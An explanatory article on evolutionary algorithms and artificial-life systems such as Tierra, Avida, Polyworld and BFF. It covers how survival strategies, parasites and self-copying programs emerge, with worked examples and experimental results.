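# Evolutionary algorithms and the open-ended discovery of survival strategies in artificial agents

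## What evolutionary search is and what counts as a survival strategy

An evolutionary algorithm repeatedly copies candidates with changes and uses a test to choose which to keep. The candidates may be robot controllers, neural networks or complete computer programs. Engineers use these algorithms to search for designs that would be hard to work out by hand. Biologists and computer scientists use them to study evolution itself, because a computer can run through thousands of generations and record every birth and death. The idea is as old as the digital computer. Taylor, Dorin and Korb (2015) trace it in *Digital Genesis* to the theoretical work of John von Neumann and the early experiments of Nils Aall Barricelli.

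Some researchers drop the engineering goal. They put artificial agents, meaning programs or robots that sense their surroundings and act on them, into a world with limited resources and let them live, reproduce and die under fixed rules. Behaviour that helps agents survive or reproduce then tends to become common, whether or not anyone intended it. Simulated agents have evolved to forage, attack each other and feed their young. Whether anything similar could happen to AI systems in commercial use is disputed.

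### The loop

Suppose an engineer wants a simulated legged robot to walk. An evolutionary algorithm for the job runs as follows.

1. The engineer fills a population with, say, 100 controllers. Each has a genome, the inherited data or code that determines how an agent is built or behaves. If the controller is a neural network, the genome is the list of its connection weights, which start at random values.
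2. The computer runs every controller and records how far the robot travels before it falls.
3. It deletes the controllers that did badly.
4. It copies the remaining ones until the population is full again, and adds a mutation to each copy: a change to the genome, usually small and random.
5. It goes back to step 2 with the new population.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) uses a walking robot as an example. Copying a genome means copying a data structure in memory, and mutating it means randomly changing some of its elements. Most of the first controllers make the robot fall over at once. A few get it slightly farther before it falls, and the next generation consists of altered copies of those controllers.

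A small reproductive advantage has a large effect when selection repeats over many generations. If a variant starts as one individual in a thousand and leaves 10% more copies per generation than its rivals, its numbers relative to theirs grow by a factor of 1.1 each generation, and it makes up half the population after about 73 generations.

### Three conditions, none of which needs a mind

The loop is one case of a more general process. In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three principles, and the later versions that Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, compares keep much the same core:

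- Variation: the individuals in a population differ.
- Heredity: offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble other individuals.
- Differential survival or reproduction: individuals with some traits last longer or leave more offspring than individuals with others.

Copying, variation and unequal survival don't require intelligence or intent. Copying errors are enough to produce variation, and survival is unequal if some variants starve or break down sooner than others. In step 3 above, the computer deletes poor walkers by comparing numbers, and the changes to the weights are random. Lehman and colleagues write that evolution lacks the foresight and intentionality of human creativity. It also doesn't need DNA or any other particular material, so it can run in a computer.

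Heredity can be quite loose. Godfrey-Smith points out that parent and offspring only have to be more alike than individuals picked at random from different generations. Mutation need not be random either, since selection can work on changes biased in a useful direction. But differences in survival alone are probably not enough. Godfrey-Smith imagines a population in which one type dies of disease faster than another while nobody reproduces. The mix of types changes, but he calls this culling and treats it as only part of evolution by natural selection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*, however, describes a 2021 proposal by Papale that does not require reproduction.

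The three conditions also do not guarantee change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses populations in which each of two types spreads only while it is the rarer one. The two types settle at equal numbers, and the population then stays the same even though selection is still acting on it. The philosopher Samir Okasha notes that a trait may also fail to spread when parents with the trait leave many offspring on average and their offspring resemble them on average, because the parents who leave many offspring may not be the ones whose offspring resemble them.

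### A written score or mere survival

The test in step 3 can be a fitness function, a formula the experimenter writes to score candidates and determine which ones the computer copies. Lehman and colleagues compare it to horse breeding, where the breeder picks the fastest or the smallest animals. *Evolutionary foraging in grids* (2026) uses a fitness function to select simulated foraging agents. Each agent's score, calculated at the end of its life, is the product of two measures, one of energy gained relative to energy spent moving and one of ground covered without retracing its steps. An agent that eats well therefore scores lower if it keeps returning to the same cells.

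Survival-based selection has no written score. Agents leave descendants only by surviving and reproducing. A typical example, from *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution* (Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues, 2024), is a grid of 100 by 100 cells with plants that regrow. An agent is born with 65 units of energy. It loses 0.1 units every time step and another 1.0 whenever it does anything other than idle. Eating a plant gives it 20 units. An agent with at least 85 units can use 30 of them to produce a single offspring, which gets a copy of its parent's network with small random changes to the weights. An agent dies if its energy falls below zero. In such worlds, according to *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020), fitness "is not defined anywhere" and emerges from survival and reproduction. The same is true when the agents are self-copying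 programs that compete for processor time, as in Tierra and Avida.

Even without a score, the experimenter still sets how much energy a step uses and a plant provides. Experiments with robots show how much such settings matter. *Embodied Evolution in Collective Robotics* (Bredeche, Haasdijk and Prieto, 2017) reviews experiments in which robots exchange genomes when they come near each other. It cites work in which environmental pressure alone led to self-sustaining behaviour, and other work in which changing the supply and value of energy changed what evolved. Success in these ecosystems depends on staying operational, and *Population Dynamics in ARIEL Robotics Systems Featuring Embodied Evolution* (2026) lists navigation, energy management and the frequency of encounters among the factors that determine success.

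The two forms of selection can also operate together, and they may then favor different behaviors. If Bredeche and colleagues' robots are given a task score, a robot can still spread its genome by meeting more robots, so evolution may produce robots that are good at meeting others but no better at the task. If the task is dangerous, behavior that raises a robot's score can also lower its chance of survival.

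*Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness* (2026) describes a system that at first scored agents on acquiring energy, then phased out the score over 2,000 generations until only physical constraints remained. Seven of twelve runs stayed evolutionarily active. The failures included populations dominated by one type and populations that drifted among inconsequential changes. Twelve runs give only a rough estimate of the success rate (95% confidence interval 30% to 82%), but the five failures show that a struggle for survival does not automatically produce anything interesting.

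The subject has since reached AI policy. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) write about AI systems that can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution, which they call evolvable AI. They discuss a distinction between "breeder" settings, which people control, and open "ecosystem" settings.

### An example with two agents

Two agents start with 10 units of energy each and die when they run out. One always rests, which uses 1 unit a step. The other always moves, which uses 2 units a step but gives it a 0.5 probability of finding 3 units of food.

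The rester lasts exactly 10 steps. The mover gains 1.5 units a step on average (0.5 × 3) and uses 2, so it loses half a unit a step and lasts about 20 steps. How long a mover lasts depends a good deal on luck, and about 3 in 100 find nothing and die after 5 steps.

If food is scarcer and a move finds it with probability 0.2, the mover gains an average of only 0.6 units a step, for a net loss of 1.4, and lasts about 7 steps. The rester still lasts 10, so it now outlives the mover.

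| Chance of food per move | Mover's average loss per step | Mover lasts | Rester lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | about 20 steps | 10 steps |
| 0.2 | 1.4 | about 7 steps | 10 steps |

Moving and resting do equally well when the probability of finding food is one in three, because their average losses are then equal. The rules set costs and gains but include no preference for either behaviour. A programmer who changed only the food supply could change which behaviour wins, perhaps without noticing.

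So far this is only culling, since neither agent reproduces. We can add a rule that an agent with 20 units of energy splits into two agents with 10 units each, both of which behave as it did. The rester can never reach 20 units, so its line ends at step 10 whatever the food supply. A mover can reach 20, but splitting creates no energy, so a family of movers can continue indefinitely only if its members gain energy on average, which requires a food probability above two in three. At a probability of 0.2, the rester outlives the typical mover but leaves no descendants.

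### Individuals, lineages and wishes

A survival strategy is an inherited way of behaving that raises the chance that an agent or its descendants persist. The definition includes both because an agent that exists for less time can leave more descendants. Godfrey-Smith gives a case in which every individual splits into two, type A after one day and type B after two, so an individual A exists for half as long as an individual B. A's numbers grow by a factor λ per day that solves 1 = 2/λ, so λ = 2. B's daily factor solves 1 = 2/λ², so λ is about 1.41. Starting from one individual of each type, there are 1,024 A's and 32 B's after ten days.

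A parent may even give up some of its own energy to help its lineage survive. Taylor-Davies and colleagues gave their agents an action that transfers one plant's worth of energy to a neighbour. Feeding an infant does nothing for the feeder's own survival, but the biologist W. D. Hamilton's rule predicts that such behaviour should spread when rb > c, where b is the benefit to the recipient, c the cost to the giver and r their genetic relatedness, which is close to 1 here because offspring are near-copies. The experimenters made life harder for infants in several ways, for instance by letting them extract less energy from food, and ran 20 simulations at each setting. Where being fed lengthened an infant's life more, agents fed others more and gave a larger share of the feeding to their own offspring. The benefit accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in the logarithm of the amount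 of feeding, and this relationship weakened considerably when the experimenters scattered newborns at random, away from their parents.

An agent can have a survival strategy without wanting itself or its offspring to survive. Wanting this would require the agent to represent survival internally as a goal and to use that representation to choose its actions.

*The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg et al., 2025) describes the largest of these simulations, with populations of over 60,000 agents that need water, energy and biomass (the material for making offspring) and receive no reward. As in the two-agent example, resting uses the fewest resources. In one representative run on a beach, agents wandered inland, could not find their way back to the sea and died, and the biomass they carried piled up on land. The population was extinct by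 about step 185,000. In a run where agents had a compass, some began around step 150,000 to walk inland, eat and return to the water, and within 50,000 steps they had cleared the beach of biomass. When agents had a compass, these trips appeared in all four runs at every world size of 256 by 256 cells or larger.

The agents' trips inland and back became common because agents whose weights happened to produce them left more copies. An observer would naturally say that the agents go inland to find food and come back to avoid dying of thirst, but each agent is a small network without memory. It takes in sensor readings and outputs action probabilities, and nothing carries a plan from one step to the next.

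Researchers can build what they call a motive into an agent. *Alife Model of Evolutionary Emergence of Purposeful Adaptive Behavior* gives its agents a "motivation" to search for food. It equals (R₀ − R)/R₀, where R is the agent's energy and R₀ an optimal level, and is zero once R exceeds R₀. This value measures hunger, and calling it a motivation adds nothing to what it does. Survival can also be very nearly the explicit objective of training. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025), the agent learns by reinforcement, adjusting its behaviour to earn reward, and earns it only while its health, food, drink and energy all stay above half of their maximum. That objective is part of the training program, and showing that the trained agent represents it as a goal of its own takes further evidence.

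### Open-endedness, self-adaptation and self-improvement

Most evolutionary runs eventually settle. In *Evolutionary foraging in grids*, the best score climbs quickly in the early generations and then fluctuates around a plateau. Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017), in *Open-endedness*, say that evolutionary algorithms usually converge on a solution or get stuck, whereas evolution on Earth has kept producing new things for billions of years. Open-ended evolution is evolution that keeps producing new kinds of organisms or behaviour instead of settling. Taylor, Bedau and colleagues, in *Open-Ended Evolution* (2016), define it loosely in similar terms and report little agreement on a precise definition or on how to measure it. Some researchers also require complexity to keep rising. Confusingly, authors sometimes call a world open-ended merely because it has no fixed goal or end point, though such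 a world can still settle.

Self-adaptation is the evolution of inherited settings, such as the mutation rate, together with the agents that carry them. In both large simulations above, the experimenters fixed the size of mutations for all agents, so it could not evolve. Bejjani and colleagues did let another setting evolve, a "temperature" that controls how randomly an agent chooses among its actions and passes from parent to child with the network weights. If the genome had also contained the size of the mutations, lineages could have evolved to differ in how much their offspring vary.

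Self-improvement is an agent's deliberate change to its own code, training or tools to perform better. The agents in these simulations do none of this; those of Taylor-Davies and colleagues keep the same weights from birth to death. In a statement on evolvable AI, HUN-REN, the Hungarian research network, predicts that such systems will be able to pass on traits acquired during use and improve by design, without "having to wait for random mutations". Those changes would be deliberate, but the systems would still fit Darwin's scheme, because selection can also work on variation that is not random. A redesigned system still meets all three conditions if its changes pass to its copies and affect how many copies there are.

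## Worlds where programs survive by copying themselves

In Taylor-Davies and colleagues' grid world, the simulator copies an agent's network when the agent has enough energy to reproduce. In Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray describes in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), the organisms have to copy themselves. Each organism is a short computer program that reproduces only if, when run, it writes a working copy of itself elsewhere in memory.

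Ray thought self-copying was essential. He argued that if the simulator does the copying, the programmer must also fix the mechanisms of selection in advance, and the organisms are "not free to invent their own fitness functions". This goes too far, since the grid world has no written score even though its simulator does the copying. But self-copying does make the copying procedure part of the genome, so mutation can change it, and most of the survival strategies that evolved in Tierra are new ways of getting copied.

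An earlier attempt by Steen Rasmussen had failed. Inspired by the programming game Core War, he put self-copying programs into a shared memory with a copy command that sometimes wrote the wrong instruction. As Ofria and Wilke recount in *Avida*, the programs soon began copying code into each other, until none of them could copy itself. Ray's system prevents this by not letting programs overwrite each other.

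### How Tierra works

Tierra is a simulated computer that runs inside a real one. Ray designed it this way partly for safety, because evolving programs that ran directly on real hardware might spread like viruses and be hard to eradicate. He also needed a language that could tolerate mutation, since a random change to ordinary machine code almost always breaks the program.

Ray's Tierra language has only 32 instructions and no numbers, so any random change to an instruction produces another valid instruction. Its programs jump to patterns instead of the numbered addresses that ordinary programs use, which become wrong as soon as a mutation shifts the code. Two of the instructions do nothing when they run and serve only as marks, written here as 0 and 1. If a jump instruction is followed by 0001, the computer searches outward in both directions for the nearest 1110, the complementary pattern,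 and continues from there. Ray generally limited the search to 200–400 instructions.

The shared memory, which Ray calls the soup, holds about 60,000 instructions. An organism can write only to its own block of memory and to one block that it reserves for its offspring, but it can read and run code anywhere in the soup.

Processor time is the scarce resource. The system goes around a circular queue and runs a few instructions of each organism in turn. If every organism gets the same number of instructions per turn, short programs have an advantage because they need fewer steps to copy themselves. Ray could also make the number proportional to an organism's size, which removes most of this advantage.

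A second queue sets the order in which organisms die. Newborns enter at the bottom, and when the soup is about 80% full, a routine called the reaper starts removing organisms from the top. An organism moves up one place when it executes an instruction that fails, so badly broken programs tend to die young and the others mostly die of old age. Ray told the University of Delaware's Messenger that without the reaper there "wouldn't be any room for anyone else to be born". The reaper frees a dead organism's memory but does not erase its code.

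Mutations come from several sources. The system flips a random bit in the soup about once for every 10,000 instructions it executes. It also flips a bit about once for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions that organisms copy, so between 3 and 8 in every 100 copies of an 80-instruction program contain a copying error. Instructions also misfire occasionally, so one that should add 1 to a number may add 0 or 2.

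Ray wrote the first organism by hand, originally to debug the simulator. It is 80 instructions long and reproduces as follows.

1. It searches for the pattern 1111, which marks its beginning, and for 1110, which marks its end.
2. It subtracts one address from the other to find its length.
3. It reserves a block of memory of that length.
4. It calls its copying code, which has the mark 1100, and this code copies the program into the new block one instruction at a time.
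5. It divides. The offspring gets a processor of its own, and the parent goes back to step 3.

The first copy takes 839 steps, and each later copy takes 813. After the system has executed about 400,000 instructions, roughly 375 of these organisms fill the soup enough for the reaper to start.

### Parasites, hosts and their successors

In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray traces the first parasite to a single flipped bit. The mutation changed 1100, which marks the copying code, into 1110, which marks the end of the program. The mutant finds this false end first and calculates its length as 45. Its offspring therefore contains only the first 45 instructions, which don't include the copying code.

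Such an organism cannot reproduce on its own. But when it calls for copying code, the search continues past its own boundary, and if an 80-instruction organism is within range, the search finds the code there. The parasite's processor then runs that code using the parasite's own address and length, which produces another parasite. In a later note, *parasites*, Ray (1996) says they replicate almost twice as fast as their hosts because they have only about half as much to copy. The host loses nothing directly, but it now has a faster competitor for space. Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run.

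The parasites cannot take over completely. When hosts become scarce, most parasites have no copying code within range. Their calls to it fail, which moves them up the reaper's queue, and they die. The hosts then recover, and the two populations rise and fall in cycles like those of predators and prey.

Some programs of 79 instructions were resistant to parasites. Ray tested one type by placing a single parasite between two copies of it in an otherwise empty soup. The parasite reproduced a little, and then its descendants died out. In the same test with the original 80-instruction program, the parasites persisted indefinitely. Ray does not explain how the resistance works. When he let evolution run freely, 79-instruction programs sometimes dominated for long periods in which parasites kept appearing but failed to spread.

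A parasite of 51 instructions could evade this resistance and coexist with the hosts. It descended in one step from the 45-instruction parasite, with seven instructions of unknown origin replacing one. Fourteen other parasites of the same length could not coexist with the resistant hosts when tested.

Other programs evolved that exploited parasites. One of these hyper-parasites, as Ray calls them, is 80 instructions long, like the ancestor, but differs from it in 19 of them. When a parasite runs the hyper-parasite's copying code, the code jumps to the hyper-parasite's reproduction loop instead of returning control to the parasite, so the parasite's processor stays there. The hyper-parasite also measures itself again after every copy, while the ancestor measures itself only once. When a captured processor runs this step, it replaces the parasite's address and length with the hyper-parasite's,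 and from then on it makes hyper-parasites. The original parasites went extinct.

That left a soup full of closely related programs, in which a shorter type evolved that could reproduce only in groups. It has 61 instructions. To return to its own beginning, it jumps to a mark at the end of the neighbour just before it in memory and runs on from there into its own code. This works only if the neighbour is similar, but it lets each organism use shorter marks, so it has less to copy. Programs of only 27 instructions then invaded these groups. They sat between two members and captured processors that passed from one to the other. The whole sequence took about a billion executed instructions.

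Some organisms also became more efficient on their own. In runs that favoured short programs, one lineage shrank to 22 instructions and could still reproduce without help. It needs 146 steps to make its first copy, while the ancestor needs 839, so with equal processor time it reproduces more than five times as fast.

### What Avida changed

In 1992 the physicist Christoph Adami tried to get Tierra's organisms to evolve solutions to arithmetic problems. According to Ofria and Wilke, Adami monitored each organism's inputs and outputs and gave it extra processor time if, for example, an output was the sum of two inputs. This worked for some simple tasks, but Tierra limited what Adami could study. In 1993 Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown began to build Avida, which is now the most widely used platform for experiments with digital organisms.

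Avida gives each organism a private memory. By default, other organisms can't read it, write to it or run the code in it, so Tierra's form of parasitism, in which an organism that has lost its copying code uses a neighbour's, is impossible.

Organisms live on a grid with at most one in each cell. The grid in *Evolution of Genome Size in Asexual Digital Organisms* has 60 by 60 cells, which caps the population at 3,600. According to the International Society for Artificial Life (ISAL), an offspring goes into a nearby cell, or into a random one if the experimenter wants a well-mixed population, and replaces any organism already there. There is no queue that moves organisms closer to death when their instructions fail. In *The effect of genetic robustness on evolvability in digital organisms*, an organism also dies if it executes 2,000 instructions without finishing a copy of itself.

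The third change made Adami's rewards part of the system. Organisms receive numbers from the environment. If an organism applies a logic function such as AND or OR to those numbers and outputs the result, its processor speeds up. The experimenter chooses which functions earn a reward and how large each reward is.

Selection in Avida depends partly on survival and partly on the designer's choices. An organism must copy itself, instruction by instruction, before another organism's offspring replaces it, and nobody assigns it a rate of reproduction. But the designer sets the rewards for computing logic functions such as AND, and computing them helps an organism only through those rewards.

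Suppose an organism needs 400 steps to copy itself and executes one step per unit of time. A mutant uses 40 more steps to compute AND. If the reward doubles its speed, it finishes in 220 units of time and leaves about 1.8 offspring for every one of its rival's. If the reward raises its speed by only 5%, it takes 419 units and loses. The computation spreads only if the reward raises speed by more than 10%, and without any reward the extra steps only slow copying. So when logic functions evolve in Avida, the organisms have found a way to compute them, but doing so helps them survive only because the experimenter rewards it.

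Researchers deliberately reintroduced parasites in Avida. *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* (Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues, 2013) describes parasites that live inside a host and run on processor time taken from it, usually 80% according to ISAL. A parasite can infect a host only if both perform at least one of the same logic functions. A host can therefore become resistant by giving up the functions that local parasites perform, though it may lose the reward for them. Selection then favours parasites that perform one of the functions the host still has. The researchers wrote the infection rule, but the functions that hosts and parasites perform evolve. Fortuna and colleagues call Ray's original parasites "cheaters", which fits because they took no processor time from their hosts.

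### Polyworld: bodies, eyes and neural networks

Tierra's organisms do almost nothing except reproduce. Larry Yaeger, then at Apple Computer, wanted to see animal-like behaviour evolve. Yaeger's *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld* describes a flat world in which food grows at random places and coloured organisms move around. Each organism sees a single row of pixels showing the view from its own position. A neural network takes this row, the organism's energy level and a random number as inputs, and its outputs control seven actions: eating, mating, fighting, moving, turning, narrowing or widening the field of view, and lighting up the front of the body.

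Every action and every neuron uses energy. Two organisms produce an offspring if they overlap and both activate their mating output strongly enough, but a fight requires only one of them to choose it. An attack reduces the victim's health, and if its health reaches zero, it becomes food. Attacks do not reduce the body's food value, so the killer can gain a lot by eating it. Large and strong organisms do better in fights but use more energy.

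The genome sets body size, strength, top speed and the general layout of the network, but not the strengths of individual connections. Those begin at random values and change with experience. The offspring inherits a mixture of both parents' genomes, with some mutations, but nothing the parents learned.

Most organisms with random networks are very bad at staying alive, so Yaeger used a hand-written score at first. If the population falls below a minimum, the simulator adds a mix of random organisms and offspring of the highest scorers. Organisms score points for eating, mating, moving, living out a full life span and dying with energy in reserve. Once births alone sustain the population, the simulator stops adding organisms, and selection depends only on survival and reproduction. Some runs reached this point without using the score, and some never reached it.

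In one early world, whose edges wrapped around, the winning organisms ran straight ahead at full speed with their eating and mating outputs always on. They hit food and each other often enough to persist. In other runs, organisms circled the edge of the world, where they met mates and the remains of earlier runners. When Yaeger made the edge deadly, a population evolved that avoided it by turning rapidly.

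Yaeger called another type "indolent cannibals". They stayed close to their parents and offspring, mated with them, fought them and ate the dead. They were most common in versions of the program where the energy given to offspring was not taken from their parents, so every birth added energy to the world. When Yaeger took this energy from the parents, the behaviour appeared only occasionally, in corners of the world. Such groups still formed when Yaeger stopped bodies from turning into food, so their main advantage was probably a constant supply of mates.

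None of these strategies needs eyesight. In later runs, some organisms sped up when they saw something, fled or fought back when attacked, or slowed down on reaching food. Some also circled food and followed other organisms, but only in the most recent run. The evidence for these behaviours is mostly what Yaeger saw on the screen. The paper reports no counts of them and no analysis of the networks responsible, and it describes only runs that became self-sustaining.

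### How much was already in the rules

| World | Built in by the designers | Found by evolution |
|---|---|---|
| Tierra | A working ancestor, a copy instruction, permission to run other organisms' code | Use of a neighbour's copying code, resistance, capture of parasites' processors |
| Avida | A working ancestor, a price list for logic functions, the rule for infection | Code that computes the functions, and the combinations of functions that hosts and parasites perform |
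| Polyworld | Seven actions, mating, bodies that turn into food | When to perform each action, and a body and network suited to it |

The most important thing researchers build into Tierra and Avida is the ancestor, the program that starts the population. Ray deliberately skipped the origin of life and started Tierra with a program that could already copy itself, which leaves open whether such a program could arise from random code.

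Tierra's first parasite was also very close to what Ray had written. A one-bit change produced it, and the system already let organisms search for patterns beyond their own boundaries and run each other's code. Avida's default settings don't let organisms run each other's code, which rules out this strategy. Ray recognised that the operating system and the instruction set together determine which relationships between organisms are possible.

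A strategy does not evolve just because the rules allow it. In Polyworld, a gene sets how green an organism looks, and other organisms can see the colour. A harmless type could in principle have evolved to resemble a dangerous one, but Yaeger had not seen this happen. Some of Tierra's later strategies differ greatly from the ancestor's. The hyper-parasite needs both a changed exit from its copying code and repeated self-measurement, and the rules specify neither. Ray had set up competition for processor time and space, and once parasites were common, other programs could exploit their processors.

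Programs also evolved to exploit the rules in ways Ray had not intended. At the end of one run of 15 billion instructions, he examined a 36-instruction program that reserved 72 places in memory for its offspring. In that run, an organism's share of processor time was equal to the size of its memory block, so the larger block doubled its share. The program also used a technique programmers call loop unrolling. It copied three instructions on each pass through its copying loop instead of one, which reduced the time spent checking and jumping back.

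Changing one rule and rerunning the world shows where a strategy comes from better than examining the finished organism does. Yaeger made two such changes to the cannibals' world. The first showed that free energy had sustained most of the behaviour. The second showed that the behaviour did not require the food supply, although the name "cannibals" suggests that food explains it.

### What happened in long runs

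Ray's long runs of Tierra only partly support his description of its evolution as open-ended. When he favoured short programs, the programs in each run shrank to a minimum length and then stayed there. That minimum was 22 instructions in one run and 27 or 30 in others, so early chance events could trap a population at a solution that was not the best.

In runs where size gave no direct advantage, organisms with lengths in the eighties dominated for the first 178 million to 1.44 billion instructions executed. Then, within one or two million more, programs about 400 to 800 instructions long took over. These communities kept changing in bursts. One or two lengths would dominate for a long time, followed by a chaotic period in which many organisms could not even produce offspring of their own length. In runs of up to 2.86 billion executed instructions, Ray never saw the communities leave that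 size range permanently.

In several days, an automatic recorder in Tierra saved more than 29,000 different self-copying programs of some 300 lengths. Not every variant has a new way of life, though, and Tierra eventually stops producing new ways of life and either settles or repeats itself. Russell Standish later measured the complexity of Tierran organisms and did not find that it grew.

Parasites kept communities more varied. Ray switched mutation off and started a soup with hosts of 20 different lengths. After 30 million instructions, only the eight shortest remained. When he repeated the run with one type of parasite added, 16 lengths were left, including the parasite's own. This was a single comparison, but it suggests that interactions between organisms can delay the takeover by one efficient program.

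Avida is fast enough that long runs are routine. In the 2000s, a desktop computer could take 10,000 organisms through 20,000 generations in a day. Ofria and Wilke report that separate populations always end up at different local optima, meaning genomes that no small change would improve. They still call evolution in Avida open-ended, and say that nobody can predict what designs will evolve.

Polyworld's runs were much shorter. Its larger populations went through about 500 generations a week. The fast runners in the wrap-around world displaced all other types and dominated until Yaeger ended the simulation. The turning organisms in the world with deadly edges kept their basic movement for many hundreds of generations, but the amount of fighting among them continued to rise and fall in waves.

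## How self-copying programs arise from random code

The chance that random code will produce a self-copying program, like the hand-written ancestors of Tierra and Avida, depends on how common such programs are. In *Origin of Life in a Digital Microcosm*, C G, LaBar and colleagues (2017) ran all of the roughly 209 billion possible eight-instruction Avida programs and found 914 self-replicators, or about one in 228 million. No shorter program could copy itself.

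Finding one particular longer program by chance is impractical. A thousand processors, each testing a million programs a second, would need about 50,000 years to find Avida's usual 15-instruction ancestor. But many different programs can replicate. *Does self-replication imply evolvability?* (2015) reports 170 replicators among 3 billion random programs of 8, 15 and 30 instructions, a rate about 13 times that for eight-instruction programs alone.

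These rates also depend on the language. Avida has ready-made instructions for reserving memory, copying an instruction and dividing, and all 914 short replicators use all three. *From Entropy to Information* (2015) points out that replicators would be very easy to find if a single instruction meant "replicate the entire sequence it is in".

### A soup with no ancestor

In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) started with only random bytes. Their language, BFF, adapts Brainfuck, a deliberately minimal programming language. Only 10 of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, and the rest do nothing. The instructions move two pointers along a tape, add one to a byte or subtract one from it, copy a byte from one pointer to the other, and repeat a loop. A program sits on the same tape that it reads and writes, so it can change its own code as it runs.

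The experiment works as follows.

1. The computer fills a "soup" with 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each.
2. It pairs programs at random and joins each pair into one tape of 128 bytes.
3. It runs the tape from the first byte, for at most 8,192 steps. The code can overwrite either program, including the part that is running.
4. It cuts the tape in the middle and puts both halves back into the soup in their new state.
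5. It mutates a few random bytes, at a rate of 0.024%, and starts the next round, called an epoch.

The soup has no built-in births, deaths or fitness scores, and a program lasts only until something overwrites it. If a program happens to copy itself over its partner, the soup then contains two copies, and each can copy itself over its next partner.

One replicator from these runs copies itself with a three-instruction loop that moves the write pointer back one byte, copies a byte, and moves the read pointer forward one byte. The loop writes the program into its partner backwards, but the copy still works because the code reads the same in both directions.

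When a replicator spreads, it spreads abruptly. Seventeen doublings are enough to turn one program into 131,072.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues detected these takeovers in two ways. The first is a measure they call high-order entropy, which is the unpredictability of single bytes minus the compressed size of the soup, both in bits per byte. Random bytes score 8 on both, so the difference is about 0. If every program were the same string of 64 different bytes, the unpredictability of single bytes would be 6 bits, but the soup would compress to almost nothing, so the difference would be close to 6.

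The second method gives every byte a label that records when and where it entered the soup, and copying a byte also copies its label. A soup begins with about 8 million different labels. The number levels off at about 3 million unless a replicator takes over, in which case it drops sharply because the descendants of a few bytes fill the soup. In one run, the labels showed that the first replicator appeared at epoch 2,355. This replicator could not tolerate zeros on the tape, and after a period that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues call "zero-poisoning", a new family of replicators took over.

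In experiments published in 2024, self-copying programs took over within 16,000 epochs in 40% of 1,000 runs. When the runs lasted only 128 epochs, 3 in 1,000 had a takeover, so few runs can have started with a successful replicator. Takeovers were about as common with mutation switched off. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arise mainly because programs modify themselves and each other.

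Other languages gave different results. Almost every soup had a takeover within 1,000 epochs in a version of Forth in which a single byte can copy itself, but none did in SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, even after billions of executions. The shortest SUBLEQ replicator that the researchers could write is 60 bytes long, and the shortest in a modified version of the language is 25. But either replicator often took over when the researchers put it into the soup by hand.

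SUBLEQ can in principle carry out any computation, so computing power alone does not make replicators likely. It also does not guarantee that they are possible. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová, 2025) describes a simulated world that can run any computation but cannot sustain self-replication, except in trivial forms. Each computing element marks the cells it has visited, and an element that enters a cell marked by another halts immediately, so no information can pass between them. In BFF, by contrast, every interaction lets one program write on another.

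### Appearing and spreading

High-order entropy detects a replicator only once it has filled much of the soup, so it misses any that appeared earlier and died out. *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026) instead tests programs individually.

The detector puts the program in the first half of a tape, fills the second half with random bytes and runs the tape. It then moves the contents of the second half to the first half, refills the second half with new random bytes and runs the tape again, for five runs in all. A program that copies itself only once, or only next to a particular partner, will probably fail in one of these runs. The detector repeats the five-run test nine times and counts how many of the program's 64 bytes survive consistently. If at least 48 do, the program counts as a replicator. The threshold is below 64 because many replicators contain unused bytes that they don't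 copy.

Knierim and colleagues used this detector to compare the soup with methods that involve no interaction. They measured the average number of programs each method tested before the first replicator appeared.

| Method | Programs tested |
|---|---|
| Programs interacting in the soup | 5 million |
| New random programs, all byte values equally likely | 29 million |
| New random programs, bytes as common as in a soup shortly before takeover | 1.7 million |
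| New random programs, half of the bytes instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the byte value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

Interaction produces self-copying programs about six times faster than uniform random sampling does. Random sampling from a better mix of bytes is about 53 times faster than interaction. A uniformly random 64-byte program contains two or three instructions on average, which is rarely enough for a copying loop. Bytes with the value 64 also help because they make it easier to set the two pointers exactly one program length apart, so that each byte is copied to the matching position in the partner program.

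The people who chose this mix knew what a replicator needs, but the soup's programs had no such help. Interaction compares better with random processes that also lack it. Knierim and colleagues also tried a slower random process that changes each existing byte with a small probability, at rates close to those in the soup. When all byte values were equally likely, this process took between 200 million and 950 million programs to produce a replicator, 40 to 190 times as many as interaction needed. With the best mix it took between 520,000 and 1.9 million, again fewer than interaction needed. So random change can explain why replicators appear, but it is fast only when the supply of bytes is favourable. Interaction is one way to get such a supply. The bytes that programs write just before a takeover are a much better mix than uniform noise, though half instructions and half filler is better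 still.

A random process that treats programs separately can produce a replicator, but the replicator cannot spread through the soup because it cannot write on other programs. Even when programs interact, many replicators fail to spread. When Agüera y Arcas and colleagues put a single working replicator into a random soup, it took over within 128 epochs only 22% of the time. In about half of its interactions, the replicator is the second program on the tape, where the first program's code may destroy it.

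In a soup of 131,072 programs, 5 million tests take about 38 epochs, yet most of the 2024 soups had no takeover after 16,000 epochs. Early replicators therefore probably died out often. The comparison is rough because the two papers mainly used different dialects of BFF.

The reanalysis also tested an explanation of complexity from Antikythera's *Origins*, a chapter of Agüera y Arcas's book *What Is Intelligence?*. The chapter argues that mutation mostly fine-tunes what already exists, and that the large steps in evolution come from mergers of simpler things that could already persist. It calls mergers "the more rapid, more creative half" of evolution. If replicators form through mergers, they should not appear in a soup where mergers are prevented.

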